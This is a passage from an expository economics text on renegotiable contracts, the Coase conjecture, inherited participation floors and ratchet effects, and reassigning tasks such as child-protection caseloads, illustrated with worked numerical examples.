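Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, compare short-term contracts with long-term ones that the parties can renegotiate. Their model has a seller and a buyer who wants at most one unit per period. For example, the seller could be a landlord and the buyer a tenant who values a flat at either 2,000 or 1,000 a month. If high-value tenants are common enough, a landlord with full commitment asks for 2,000 a month forever and turns low-value tenants away.

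On monthly leases, a tenant who agrees to pay more than 1,000 reveals a high value and faces a rent of 2,000 from then on, so high-value tenants hold out for the low rent. A long lease protects them against later increases. But a tenant who turns down an expensive lease looks like a low-value tenant, and the landlord then wants to offer a cheaper one, so high-value tenants can wait for the cheaper lease.

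Ronald Coase described a similar problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. Once the most eager buyers have bought, the seller wants to cut the price for the rest, so eager buyers wait. The Coase conjecture is that a seller who can change prices very quickly will sell to everyone almost at once, at a price close to what the good is worth to the least eager buyer. Hart and Tirole find that the best long-term contract with renegotiation closely resembles the outcome for such a seller.

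In Meng-Yu Liang's lecture notes on their model, the landlord's profit is highest under full commitment, lower with long leases that the parties can renegotiate, and lowest with short leases. The plans in the table above have the same ranking, with profits of 10, 9.75 and 9.625. Liang notes that a landlord who can't recognize past tenants earns the full-commitment profit even on short leases, because the landlord has no knowledge to use against them. Similarly, the firm in the running example would earn 5 a year if it hired new workers each year.

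### Renegotiating without limit

In the two-year example, the firm renegotiates after high-cost workers have spent a year making only 2 units. If the firm could renegotiate as soon as a worker picked a contract, it would ask high-cost workers for 3 units in the first year too. A low-cost worker could then earn 3 a year by posing as high-cost, and the firm's profit would fall to 4.75 a year.

Strulovici (2017), in *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, proves that frequent renegotiation leads to efficient contracts. In each round, the principal proposes a menu of contracts, and the agent accepts one or keeps the last contract they agreed on. There is then a small chance that talks end and the latest agreed contract takes effect. As this chance approaches zero, every equilibrium converges to the same outcome, in which both types of agent get efficient contracts. The model also applies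 to an ongoing job in which the current contract runs until the parties replace it. In that case, the chance of talks ending represents the weight on the current period.

The principal can always give up on reducing rents and offer both types their efficient contracts. To do better, it has to keep the high-cost worker's output low for a while, so that posing as high-cost is unattractive. But if the next offer always comes soon, a low-cost worker loses almost nothing by waiting for it.

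Frequent renegotiation can be very costly for the firm because the efficient contracts don't depend on how common each type is. Suppose 90% of workers in the running example were low-cost. Under full commitment, the firm would hire only those workers, pay them their cost and earn 7.2 a year. With frequent renegotiation it would earn 4.95, because it couldn't commit to making no further offer to workers who rejected its first one, and low-cost workers would hold out for the later offer.

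The outcome does depend on the contract already in force. The table applies Strulovici's result to workers who all start on the same contract.

| Contract in force | New low-cost contract | New high-cost contract | Who gains besides the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 units for 7 | 3 units for 6 | Low-cost workers, from 0 to 3 |
| 2 units for 4 | 4 units for 7 | 3 units for 6 | Low-cost workers, from 2 to 3 |
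| 3.5 units for 7 | 4 units for 7.5 | 3 units for 6 | Nobody |
| 5 units for 10 | 4 units for 9 | 3 units for 7 | High-cost workers, from 0 to 1 |

If the old output lies between the two efficient levels, the firm can move each type to its efficient output and keep the whole gain. If the old contract requires too much work, high-cost workers gain. Low-cost workers get 5 from the old contract, so the firm must pay them 9 to move to 4 units. A high-cost worker could take that new contract and gain 1, so the firm must offer high-cost workers a gain of 1 as well. The right to keep an old contract can therefore be worth more than the contract itself, because it also affects what the firm has to offer next.

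In Strulovici's model, the principal proposes nearly efficient contracts from the start, so an observer would see little renegotiation. Contracts in a workplace may therefore rarely change even when both sides could easily change them.

Poitevin and Beaudry (1993), in *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships*, also allow endless renegotiation before the parties carry out the contract, but find that the final contract may still be inefficient. Their model is a signaling game, where an informed party's choices can reveal what it knows. Strulovici's principal makes all the offers and has no private information, so the offers reveal nothing. Dewatripont and Maskin report that the best contract is the same whichever side proposes in a two-period model with a single chance to renegotiate, but that this no longer holds with three or more periods.

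It also matters whether the principal can reopen a contract that the other side has accepted. Zihao Li's *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2026) studies a data broker who can make a new offer after a refusal but can't change a completed sale. If the broker can offer a full menu, the full-commitment outcome occurs immediately. By the same logic, if signed contracts were final in the running example, the firm could offer its usual menu and earn 5 a year. The firm's inability to commit to its next offer does little harm if everyone accepts the first one and nobody can reopen the signed contracts.

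### When one side can end the contract

In the models so far, the principal needs the other side's consent to replace a contract. But in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023), the seller of a durable good can cancel a contract at any time without the buyer's consent. The contract can store information that the seller doesn't have, much as a trusted mediator could, and that information is lost if the seller cancels.

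For example, suppose the good is worth 2 to 80% of buyers and 1 to the rest, and everyone is very patient. Under the contract, buyers report their valuations, and the reports stay secret. Those who report 2 have a three-in-four chance of buying immediately, at a price of about 1.11. Everyone else buys at a random later date, at the valuation they reported. The wait is long enough that a later sale is worth two-thirds as much as an immediate one. A buyer with a valuation of 2 expects to gain 2/3 whether they report 2 or 1, so they have no reason to lie.

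After the first sales, half the remaining buyers have a high valuation, and the contract is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 to the seller. If she canceled it, she couldn't tell these buyers from the others. She could sell to everyone at 1 or to half of them at 2, and would earn 1 either way, so she has no reason to cancel. At the start, she therefore expects to earn about 1.07 instead of the 1 that the Coase conjecture predicts.

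Brzustowski and colleagues prove that this kind of advantage doesn't disappear as the parties become more patient. Their result is about the seller's best equilibrium, while Strulovici's covers all equilibria.

A seller who can cancel freely does better than the Coase conjecture predicts, while Strulovici's principal, who needs the agent's consent, can't avoid a similar loss to the one the conjecture predicts. The main reason is that Strulovici's principal sees what the agent accepts, while the contract in the other model hides the buyer's answer. Strulovici's assumption seems closer to the truth for ordinary jobs, because an employer usually sees how much each worker produces. A firm that has watched someone make 4 units for 6.5 knows that this worker is low-cost, even if the contract hides the worker's answers.

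Employers can also break contracts and pay the penalty. In the running example, a firm that owed a low-cost worker a rent of 2.5 in the second year would break the contract if the penalty were less than 2.5. If the firm paid 8 in the first year, only 1 would be at stake. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Hongcheng Li, 2026) considers principals who know better than the other side how tempted they will be to break a promise. Under a standard restriction on what the other side can believe, every principal does only as well as one known to have the least commitment power. A reliable employer would therefore gain nothing from reliability that its workers couldn't see.

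Some contracts instead let the agent ask for new terms. Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, show that such an escape clause can benefit a principal who can't write a separate contract for every type. In a one-year version of the running example, a firm that can write only one contract does best by offering everyone 3 units for 6, and earns 4.5. Suppose it instead writes a contract for 4 units for 7 and lets workers cancel it and wait for a new offer. High-cost workers cancel, and the firm offers them 3 units for 6. Low-cost workers earn 3 either way, so they have no reason to cancel, and the firm earns 4.75. It would earn 5 if it could write a separate contract for each type in advance. Dewatripont and Maskin's claim that renegotiation can only hurt applies to contracts that can cover everything, so this result doesn't contradict it.

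Tangerås and Gick find that, with many types of agent, the clause should cover those with the highest costs. Agents who use the clause sometimes understate their costs to keep the principal from learning them exactly. As a result, the principal makes at most two different new offers, however many types the clause covers, and a vaguely worded clause can work almost as well as a detailed one.

Tangerås and Gick give the example of Sweden's Electricity Act, which lets a network owner ask the regulator to change its revenue cap if circumstances call for a substantial increase or "other valid reasons apply". The regulator must then provide a modified contract, but the law requires only that the new contract also be a revenue cap. In their model, an agent who uses the clause gives up the original contract and has to rely on the principal's next offer.

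## Designing one new scheme when every type has its own floor

Under the enforceable contracts above, each worker had a right only to the contract they had picked. A collective agreement can instead protect the whole menu, so that anyone, including a new hire, can insist on any of last year's contracts. Suppose the firm must also offer everyone the same new menu, so it can't target individual workers. It still knows what each type could get by refusing the new menu. Low-cost workers could get more, because they can do any job on the old menu at lower cost.

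### What the floor does to the two contracts

In the running example, let the low-cost worker's floor be R and the high-cost worker's floor be 0. Only the gap between the floors affects output. If both floors rose equally, for example because the value of unemployment rose, pay would rise but output would not change.

A low-cost worker must now get at least R, and still at least q₂, which is what they could save by posing as high-cost. The firm pays no more than it has to, so the low-cost worker's rent is the larger of R and q₂. The two types are equally likely, so the firm picks q₂ to maximise

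sq₂ − q₂²/2 − 2q₂ − max(R, q₂).

As long as q₂ is below R, another unit from the high-cost worker adds nothing to the low-cost worker's rent, and it is worth making if s − q₂ is more than 2. Once q₂ is above R, each unit also adds 1 to the rent, so s − q₂ has to be more than 3. This gives three cases:

- If R is below s − 3, the floor has no effect. The high-cost worker makes s − 3 units and the rent is s − 3.
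- If R is between s − 3 and s − 2, the high-cost worker makes R units and the rent is R.
- If R is above s − 2, the high-cost worker makes the efficient s − 2 units and the rent is R.

The rent is therefore the larger of R and s − 3. The table shows the best menu at s = 5 for different floors.

| Low-cost worker's floor | Low-cost contract | High-cost contract | High-cost worker's gain | Expected profit |
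|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 4 units for 6 | 2 units for 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 4 units for 6.5 | 2.5 units for 5 | 0 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 4 units for 7 | 3 units for 6 | 0 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 4 units for 8 | 3 units for 6 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 5 units for 10 | 3 units for 6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 units for 11 | 3 units for 7 | 1 | 2.5 |

A higher floor removes the distortion. If low-cost workers are entitled to a payoff of 3 anyway, the firm saves nothing by making the high-cost workers' contract less tempting to them, so it asks high-cost workers for the efficient 3 units.

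Raising the floor from 2 to 3 costs the firm 0.25 and gives workers 0.5 on average, so the total rises from 6 to its maximum of 6.25. The first small increases cost the firm almost nothing, because the extra output from high-cost workers nearly offsets the extra rent. A floor of 2.1, for example, lowers the firm's profit by only 0.0025. Between 3 and 4, the total stays at 6.25, and a higher floor only moves money from the firm to low-cost workers.

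The floor can also create jobs. At s = 3, the firm would normally turn high-cost workers away, since hiring them would mean paying rent to everyone else. If low-cost workers already have a floor of 1, the firm hires high-cost workers to make 1 unit each.

### When high-cost workers want the other contract

Above R = s − 1, raising low-cost workers' pay to meet their floor would also attract high-cost workers. At s = 5 and R = 4, the low-cost contract is 4 units for 8, and a high-cost worker who took it would just break even. If the floor were 4.5 and the firm only raised the pay to 8.5, high-cost workers would take that contract too. A boom could leave a floor this high. The one-period optimum at s = 8 gives low-cost workers a rent of 5, and they would keep that floor if demand then fell to s = 5.

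To keep high-cost workers from taking the low-cost contract, the firm first raises the output that contract requires, which is better for the firm than paying them to stay with their own. Each extra unit costs a low-cost worker 1, which the firm has to reimburse, but would cost a high-cost worker 2, so it makes the contract less attractive to high-cost workers by 1. As long as R is no more than s, the firm sets low-cost output at R. When R exceeds s, it sets low-cost output at s and pays high-cost workers R − s, because units beyond s have negative value to the firm even before counting effort.

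Lewis and Sappington (1989) named this kind of conflict in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*. Workers are usually tempted only to exaggerate their costs. But if low-cost workers have a good enough fallback, the firm has to offer generous terms to anyone who appears to be low-cost, so high-cost workers are tempted to understate their costs. Lewis and Sappington found that output can then be above or below the efficient level. In the running example, low-cost workers with a floor of 5 make 5 units when 4 would be efficient.

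A starting contract that pays every worker 10 for 5 units also creates floors of 5 for the low-cost worker and 0 for the high-cost worker. Under Strulovici's frequent renegotiation, a firm that starts there ends up with efficient contracts but earns only 3.25. If the firm can make one final offer instead, it keeps the low-cost worker at 5 units and earns 3.5.

The firm's choices also depend on whose offer created the floor. If a rival made the offer, the firm would let low-cost workers go once R rose above 6.25 and hire only high-cost workers. A firm bound by its own old menu can't do that, because workers who refuse the new offer stay on the old terms.

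### Why the floor can bind in the middle

With many types, the workers who gain least from a new scheme may be neither the most nor the least efficient. Suppose unit costs range evenly from 1 to 2. Write q(c) for the output of a worker with cost c, and U(c) for what that worker has left after subtracting costs from pay. By posing as someone with a slightly higher cost, a worker saves the difference on every unit that person makes. Adding up these small steps gives the envelope formula:

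U(c) = U(2) + ∫ q(z) dz, with the integral running from c to 2.

This is the many-type version of u₁ = u₂ + q₂. It means U falls as cost rises, at a rate equal to output. If everyone's fallback is 0, the firm only has to check that the highest-cost worker is willing to stay, since everyone else gets more.

But a floor inherited from an old menu also falls as a worker's cost rises, at a rate equal to the worker's output under the old menu. Suppose the new menu asks efficient workers to produce more than before and inefficient workers to produce less. Efficient workers gain because they earn a rent on the extra units, and inefficient workers gain because they do less of the work that was costly for them. Workers in the middle, whose output hardly changes, gain least, so the floor binds on them.

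For example, suppose s = 5 and everyone has a right to an old contract of 3.5 units for 7. The efficient output is 5 − c, which ranges from 4 units down to 3. The firm has to weigh how each worker's output affects the rents of others:

- For workers with costs below the middle group, an extra unit at cost c raises the rent of everyone whose cost is lower, a share c − 1 of the workforce. The firm treats the unit as if it cost 2c − 1 and asks for 6 − 2c units.
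- For workers with costs above the middle group, an extra unit makes their contract less tempting to people with even higher costs, a share 2 − c of the workforce. The firm treats the unit as if it cost 2c − 2 and asks for 7 − 2c units.

The first formula gives the old output of 3.5 units for a worker whose cost is 1.25, and the second gives it for a worker whose cost is 1.75. Workers with costs between these values, half the workforce, keep the old contract, even though 3.5 units is efficient only for a worker whose cost is exactly 1.5. The firm changes the other workers' output by less than would be efficient.

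Under the new scheme, the lowest-cost and highest-cost workers each gain about 0.06, and the middle half gain nothing. The firm's profit rises half as much as it would if the firm could see every worker's costs and still had to respect their floors.

The new pay schedule has a kink at the old contract's 3.5 units. Workers get at most 1.25 for each unit above that level and lose at least 1.75 for each unit below it. A worker whose cost lies between these rates keeps doing 3.5 units.

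*Participation constraints in adverse selection models* (Jullien, 2000) derives the best contract when reservation utility varies with type in more general ways. Jullien finds that rent need not rise steadily with efficiency, so middle types may get only their reservation utility, and the principal may choose not to contract with them.

The shape of the floor, which Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare (1995) study in *On countervailing incentives*, also affects how much workers produce. When the old menu has only one contract, as in this example, all the workers held to their floor must produce the same amount. If it has several, those workers keep producing the different amounts they produced before.

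### Choosing the floor on purpose

A floor left over from last year's contracts may not suit anyone. Dworczak and Muir (2023), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, ask what floor a designer would choose in advance. In their model, the designer gives an agent a menu of rights over some resource, such as a radio frequency or a rented flat. The agent may then invest in the resource. Later a principal makes the agent an offer, and the agent can always fall back on any right in the menu. The principal may have different goals from the designer, or may be the same designer at a later date, with different priorities.

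The floor again binds on middle types. In the simplest case, the principal pays agents who value the resource little to give up their rights, lets those who value it highly have all of it, and leaves those in between with exactly what their rights guarantee. In one of Dworczak and Muir's examples, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a regulator cares equally about efficiency and revenue. If the resource is worth 1/2 in another use, the regulator buys out agents who value it below 1/6 and gives it to those who value it above 1/2.

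These cutoffs don't depend on which rights the agent holds. In the example with 3.5 units, by contrast, a different old contract would have changed which workers kept their old terms. The difference arises because the agent's value and the principal's payoff here both rise in proportion to the amount of the resource, so the principal has no reason to adjust the amount gradually.

The designer never needs more than two rights in the menu, and one of them can be an option to keep the resource at a fixed price. If there is no investment to encourage, that option is enough by itself. Any more complicated floor is equivalent to an average of such options, and the designer's payoff is the average of the payoffs from each, so at least one of them must do at least as well. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) confirms this result for a seller who maximises revenue. When the buyer has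 such an option, the seller either offers the good below the guaranteed price or adds a lottery for the good at an even lower price.

A guaranteed price often has no effect on who gets the good. Dworczak and Muir consider a tenant with a right to renew at a set rent. If market rents rise far enough, the landlord pays the tenant to leave. If they fall far enough, the landlord offers a renewal at less than the set rent. The right affects who occupies the flat only when market rents are in between. Dworczak and Muir note that a British law of 1954 gives many business tenants a right to renew.

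They also apply their model to the ratchet on targets. A small supplier has to invest before it can make parts for a large firm. The large firm will learn about the supplier's costs as they work together, and could then push down the price. If the large firm can't verify the investment, the best protection it can offer is generally a promise to buy up to a certain number of parts at one price, and any number at a lower price. If it can verify an expensive investment, it does better to offer an upfront payment and one guaranteed price. The supplier invests because of this floor, so the large firm wants to create it.

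### Reassigning work when pay can't change

In the examples so far, the principal could use money to bring people up to their floor. Many public employers can't, because their pay scales are fixed. *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) studies how such an employer could reassign tasks to the people who do them best without making anyone worse off.

The example is child protection in Michigan. When someone reports suspected maltreatment, a local office has 24 hours to assign an investigator, who decides whether the child should go into foster care. Offices use a rotation, so each investigator gets roughly the same mix of cases. The rotation is even-handed, but it ignores that some investigators are better at certain cases and that some find certain cases more draining.

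Baron and colleagues divide cases into high-risk and low-risk. An investigator's type is the number of low-risk cases they would find as burdensome as one high-risk case. Their floor is how burdensome they find the workload under the rotation, so it differs between investigators even though they all had the same cases. Instead of using money, the office can compensate someone for taking on more high-risk cases by giving them fewer low-risk ones.

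*Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains the solution with an office where everyone has five hard and five easy tasks. Each person can keep this assignment or trade tasks at two personal rates, one for each direction. Someone with rates of 2 and 3 can give up two easy tasks for each extra hard one. Trading all their easy tasks this way would leave them with 7.5 hard ones. They can also take on three easy tasks for each hard one they give up, and trading all their hard tasks would leave them with 20 easy ones. At these rates, a person who finds a hard task less than twice as burdensome as an easy one prefers the hard tasks, and a person who finds it more than three times as burdensome prefers the easy ones. Anyone in between keeps the old assignment.

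The gap between the rates is the same kind of kink as in the pay schedule above. An ordinary market would have one rate for everybody, which would suit workers' preferences but not account for how well they do each task. Personal rates let the office steer people toward tasks they do well. If someone is especially good at hard cases, a higher second rate discourages them from trading those cases away, although anyone who still does so must take on more easy ones. Baron and colleagues prove that two rates per person are enough when the office is large and preferences are distributed fairly regularly. Without that regularity, some people may need up to four.

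In a small office, the trades that investigators want may not match up. Each investigator then chooses only the direction to trade, and the office decides how many trades to carry out. An investigator is still never worse off than under the old assignment, because every trade is at a rate they accepted.

To set the rates, the office has to know who is good at what. That is hard to measure, because nobody can see what would have happened to a child in foster care if the child had stayed at home. But the rotation gives investigators in the same office similar cases, so the office can compare them. Suppose one investigator places 2% of children in foster care and leaves another 9% in homes where they are later maltreated. A colleague places 3% and leaves 8%. The colleague places one percentage point more and misses one point fewer, so the two must place the same share of children unnecessarily.

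Baron and colleagues applied this method to 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators between 2008 and 2016. They counted a child as maltreated if a new investigation followed within six months. They also surveyed Michigan investigators, who would on average trade one high-risk case for about 3.6 low-risk ones, though answers varied widely. In past records, investigators who happened to get an above-median share of high-risk cases were 54% more likely to leave at any given time, which also suggests that these cases are harder on investigators.

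The researchers then simulated the new system, drawing investigators' preferences from the survey answers. The table compares the results with those of an equal split of cases and with what the office could achieve if it knew everyone's preferences.

| Change from an equal split | Investigators choose | Office knows preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary foster placements | −13.9% | −39.2% |
| Maltreated children left at home | −1.5% | −4.3% |
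| All foster placements | −2.6% | −6.6% |
| Combined social cost | −5.9% | −16.7% |

Private information therefore costs the office almost two-thirds of the possible gain. Investigators benefit too, with 26% of them at least 10% better off.

A naive reassignment, which keeps each investigator's total number of cases the same and ignores their preferences, does better for children in simulation. But it leaves 27% of investigators at least 10% worse off. Investigators with above-average skill at high-risk cases and above-average dislike of them lose the most, 38% on average, because the office sends them more of these cases without reducing their total. Many of them might quit a service that already struggles to keep staff, in which case the simulation would overstate the gains.

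These results come from simulations, and no office has tried the system. The percentage for unnecessary placements is less certain than the others, because the researchers had to estimate how many there were to begin with. But they found improvements under several other assumptions about preferences, and larger improvements in the five biggest counties, where people who want to trade are easier to match.

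Cases arrive one at a time, so the office can't assign them all at the start. Investigators state their preferences once, and the office calculates a target number of each kind of case for each investigator. It then gives each new case to whoever has received the smallest share of their target so far. The floor holds only approximately because nobody knows exactly how many cases will come. In the simulations, no investigator lost more than the equivalent of 10 low-risk cases, while the average workload was equivalent to 562.

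Here, only the set of cases received changes over time. The floor is always the old rotation, so an investigator who gains from the reform has no right to keep that gain in the next reform. They would have that right if floors moved with each new scheme.

An office that kept updating its performance estimates could still create a ratchet on targets, in which investigators do badly on purpose to get easier assignments. Baron and colleagues show that this risk is limited. Under a somewhat stronger condition on preferences, investigators who do better at the kind of case they specialise in get better terms for taking it, so those who have stated their preferences honestly can't gain by doing slightly worse on those cases. An investigator might still gain by both misstating preferences and doing worse, but would have to accept a less suitable caseload first.

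### Allowing small losses

An employer might accept making some workers slightly worse off. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) lets each worker's expected workload rise to at most β times its old level. No worker's expected workload can rise when β = 1, while β = 1.1 allows an increase of up to 10%.

A little slack can let an employer reassign work without asking workers what they prefer. Suppose two workers each have five hard and five easy tasks, and the employer knows only that a hard task is between one and three times as burdensome as an easy one. The employer wants to give the first worker six hard and four easy tasks, and the second worker four hard and six easy ones. The first worker's load rises most if a hard task is three times as burdensome, in which case it goes from 20 to 22, an increase of 10%. The second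 worker's load never rises. The employer can therefore order this swap if β is 1.1.

If β is 1, it can't order any swap. To be sure the first worker isn't harmed, it would have to take away three easy tasks when it adds one hard task. But the second worker would then have four hard and eight easy tasks, and would be worse off unless they found hard tasks at least three times as burdensome as easy ones.

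Valenzuela-Stookey proves that this holds generally when workers' preferences could lie anywhere in the same range and each worker currently does some of every task. With a strict floor, the employer can't improve on the old assignment unless it gives workers a choice. With a looser floor, offering a choice can still help if workers differ in how well they do the tasks, but a fixed reassignment may be better.

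He also asks which choices are simple enough for workers to get right. His strict test requires the worst result of the recommended choice to be at least as good as the best result of any other. Within a broad class of schemes, the menus that pass let each worker keep the old assignment or move away from it in one of a few directions, no two of which reduce the same task.

The two-rate menu passes only if the second rate is at least as high as the first. Suppose the first rate were higher, so that a worker could drop three easy tasks for each extra hard one, or take on two easy tasks for each hard one given up. A worker who found hard tasks 2.5 times as burdensome as easy ones would gain from either trade, and the better choice would depend on how many trades the employer decided to carry out.

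## A myopic firm bound by its last mechanism

So far the workers' floors have been fixed numbers, and the firm has had to design only one new menu. If each year's menu sets the next year's floors, the firm has to solve a similar problem every year.

### How one year's menu limits the next

Write Uₜ(c) for what a worker with unit cost c gains from the menu in year t, and Rₜ(c) for the floor of a worker with that cost. The law of motion, which links one year to the next, is

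Rₜ₊₁(c) = Uₜ(c).

The firm must give every type at least its floor, so Uₜ₊₁(c) ≥ Rₜ₊₁(c) = Uₜ(c), and no type's gain can fall from one year to the next.

This doesn't depend on demand, the number of types or how far ahead the firm looks. It holds for each type separately, so the firm can't offset a loss to low-cost workers by giving more to high-cost ones. Older menus don't matter, because last year's menu already gave every type at least as much as any menu before it. The firm can always meet the floors by offering last year's menu again, though this may no longer be profitable.

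Each worker's floor depends on their current type, so a worker whose cost has changed since last year has the floor for the new cost.

As before, the firm can't use what it has learned about particular workers to target its offers. This holds if workers' costs change at random every year, so the firm can't infer this year's cost from last year's choice, or if the firm has to make the same offer to a whole group. Either way, a worker's choice this year doesn't affect the offers they get next year, so they pick the contract that suits them best now.

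### Four years of changing demand

Suppose demand in the running example is 5, 4, 6 and 5. A myopic firm offers the most profitable menu for the current year, so the low-cost worker's rent is the larger of the floor and s − 3. The high-cost worker's floor stays at 0 throughout.

| Year | Demand | Low-cost worker's floor | Low-cost contract | High-cost contract | Rent (without floors) | Profit (without floors) |
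|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 units for 6 | 2 units for 4 | 2 (2) | 5 (5) |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 units for 5 | 2 units for 4 | 2 (1) | 2.25 (2.5) |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 units for 8 | 3 units for 6 | 3 (3) | 8.5 (8.5) |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 units for 7 | 3 units for 6 | 3 (2) | 4.75 (5) |

In year 2, the floor keeps the firm from cutting the rent to 1, so the firm leaves high-cost output at the efficient 2 units. In year 3, demand is high enough for the firm to choose a rent of 3, and the floor has no effect. In year 4, demand and the workforce are the same as in year 1, but the firm can't go back to its first menu. It pays low-cost workers 7 instead of 6 for the same 4 units, and its profit is 4.75 instead of 5.

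The rent in any year is therefore the highest that the firm has ever wanted to pay:

rent in year t = the largest value of s − 3 in any year up to t.

With the floors, the firm earns 20.5 over the four years instead of 21, while the average worker gains 5 instead of 4. The total is higher because high-cost workers produce the efficient output in years 2 and 4.

The firm's profit depends on the order of good and bad years as well as on how good or bad they are. If the same four levels of demand came in rising order (4, 5, 5, 6), the floors would never bind and the firm would earn the full 21. In falling order (6, 5, 5, 4), low-cost workers would get a rent of 3 every year and the firm would earn 19.75. A growing firm may therefore not notice that it's accumulating obligations until its first bad year.

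### When a slump raises the floor too

The rent formula holds only if demand never falls more than 3 below its earlier peak. In a deeper slump, the firm must also pay high-cost workers to stay with their own contract, and that payment then becomes their floor.

Suppose demand alternates between 9 and 5. In the first boom, the low-cost worker gets a rent of 6 and the high-cost worker gets none. In the slump that follows, the firm still owes the low-cost worker 6 and has to give the high-cost worker 1. When demand returns to 9, the firm again wants the high-cost worker to make 6 units, so the low-cost worker must get 6 more than the high-cost worker. But the high-cost worker now has a floor of 1, so the low-cost worker gets 7.

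| Demand | Low-cost worker's gain | High-cost worker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |

Each full cycle adds 1 to what the firm owes every worker, although no boom is bigger than the first. A myopic firm that went through enough of these cycles would make losses even in booms. In practice it would close or break the agreement long before then, so the law of motion can't hold forever in an industry with large enough swings.

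### Workers who get lighter workloads instead of pay

Valenzuela-Stookey applies the same law of motion to a firm that can automate some of its workers' tasks. The firm makes its product from two kinds of task, A and B. Workers belong to groups, and the firm knows how well each group does each task, but not how much each worker dislikes the tasks.

A worker's type, θ, is the number of units of B that the worker finds as burdensome as one unit of A. A worker of type θ who does a units of A and b units of B has a workload of θa + b, measured in units of B. Wages are fixed, and the firm can't give this worker a workload above R(θ).

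This is close to the running example. Units of A take the place of output, θ takes the place of the unit cost, and the firm rewards workers by taking away units of B instead of paying them more. The main difference is that it can't take away more B than the worker has. A rent is now a workload below the maximum, and the floor under a worker's utility becomes a ceiling on the workload. The law of motion is

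Rₜ₊₁(θ) = θaₜ(θ) + bₜ(θ),

so a type's workload can never rise.

Valenzuela-Stookey gives several reasons why a firm might face such a ceiling. It may want to avoid burnout and resignations. It may need workers to accept a new system, and so promise that nobody will be worse off than under the old one. Or workers may have a right to some default set of tasks. In his later paper on how much choice to give workers, he also gives each worker a right to a default assignment, with the terms of the current contract as one example.

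Only some of these reasons lead to a ratchet. If the ceiling is the point at which people burn out, an easy year doesn't lower it. The ceiling moves only if workers compare each new system with the last one, or have a right to keep what the last one gave them. Valenzuela-Stookey adopts the law of motion on the grounds that the ceiling reflects what workers have become used to, so it should change when the system does.

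The machine also has costs, including computing power, but the firm knows them. To divide the work, the firm considers what one more unit of each task would cost if workers did it. The value of having a particular group do that unit is this cost minus what the firm spends when that group does it. The firm then offers each group the menu that produces the most value.

Better machines change these values, and the same improvement can push one group toward A and another toward B. Suppose a machine improves at A, and the cost of getting one more unit done by workers drops from 4 to 3 for A and from 4 to 3.5 for B. For a group that costs the firm 1 per unit of A and 2 per unit of B, the value of A falls from 3 to 2 and the value of B falls from 2 to 1.5, so A becomes less attractive relative to B. For a group that costs 1 and 3, the value of A falls from 3 to 2 and the value of B falls from 1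 to 0.5. A was worth three times as much as B and is now worth four times as much, so the firm moves this group toward A even though the machine has taken over some of that task.

### Choosing who swaps tasks

Suppose every worker in a group starts with 10 units of A and 10 of B, and θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, so everyone finds A at least as burdensome as B. The initial ceiling is R(θ) = 10θ + 10, and a unit of either task is worth 1 to the firm.

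The firm can offer workers the chance to give up all 10 units of A for 10x more units of B. Workers whose θ is above x accept, which is a share 2 − x of the group. The firm gains 10x − 10 on each of them, so its average gain per worker is

(2 − x)(10x − 10).

The average value per worker is highest at x = 1.5, where it rises from 20 to 22.5. Half the workers then do 25 units of B, and the other half keep their 10 units of each task. A higher x would get more work out of each person who swaps, but fewer would swap. *Mechanism Reform* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in setting exchange rates for child-protection investigators.

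A swap in the other direction isn't worth offering, because the firm values the two tasks equally and a worker with a θ of 1.2 would do at most 8⅓ more units of A in exchange for doing 10 fewer units of B.

If the firm knew each worker's θ, it would have everyone do only B and give each person their maximum workload. The average value would be 25, so the firm loses half the possible gain because θ is private. The rents go to workers who strongly dislike A. For example, a worker with a θ of 2 started with a workload of 30 and now has a workload of 25.

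This first reform changes the shape of the ceiling. R(θ) was a straight line because everyone had the same tasks. It's now flat above θ = 1.5, because everyone in that range does 25 units of B. Baron and colleagues' solution for investigators relies on a status quo that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, as under a rotation. After one round of choices, the status quo does depend on preferences. Valenzuela-Stookey's solution allows ceilings of any shape, so it can handle second and later reforms.

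### When a worthless task is still useful

Suppose machines became so good at A that having workers do it was worth nothing. Starting from the original jobs, the firm in the example would have everyone do 20 units of B. It couldn't ask for more, because the worker with a θ of 1 started with a workload of 20, and any worker could choose the smallest job on offer that contains only B.

Now suppose θ is spread evenly from 1 to 3 instead. The firm would do better to leave workers whose θ is below 1.5 with 10 units of worthless A and 10 of B, and have everyone else do 25 units of B. That's worth 21.25 per worker, compared with 20 if everyone did only B. The worthless A discourages other workers from choosing the job with only 10 units of B. It serves the same purpose as the low output in the high-cost worker's contract in the running example.

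Valenzuela-Stookey's main theorem on automation depends on whether this can happen. He says that a group has low heterogeneity if

1 − θₘᵢₙ/θ ≤ F(θ) ≤ θ/θₘₐₓ for every θ,

where F(θ) is the share of workers whose type is at most θ. If types are evenly spread, this means that the highest θ is at most twice the lowest, so the range from 1 to 2 just qualifies.

When every group has low heterogeneity, moving work to machines lowers the marginal cost of having workers do either task. It also reduces the surplus from every group and never gives any group more of both tasks. If heterogeneity is high, some increases in automation have the opposite effects. Giving a worker task A can then help the firm get more of task B done, so taking A away can make B more expensive.

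A firm that can choose its output freely would avoid some of the cases where this happens, because it could lower its costs by giving workers *more* of the automated task. Valenzuela-Stookey finds an example in which the opposite effects remain even when the firm has this freedom, but does not establish whether they always do.

### Specialisation that goes only one way

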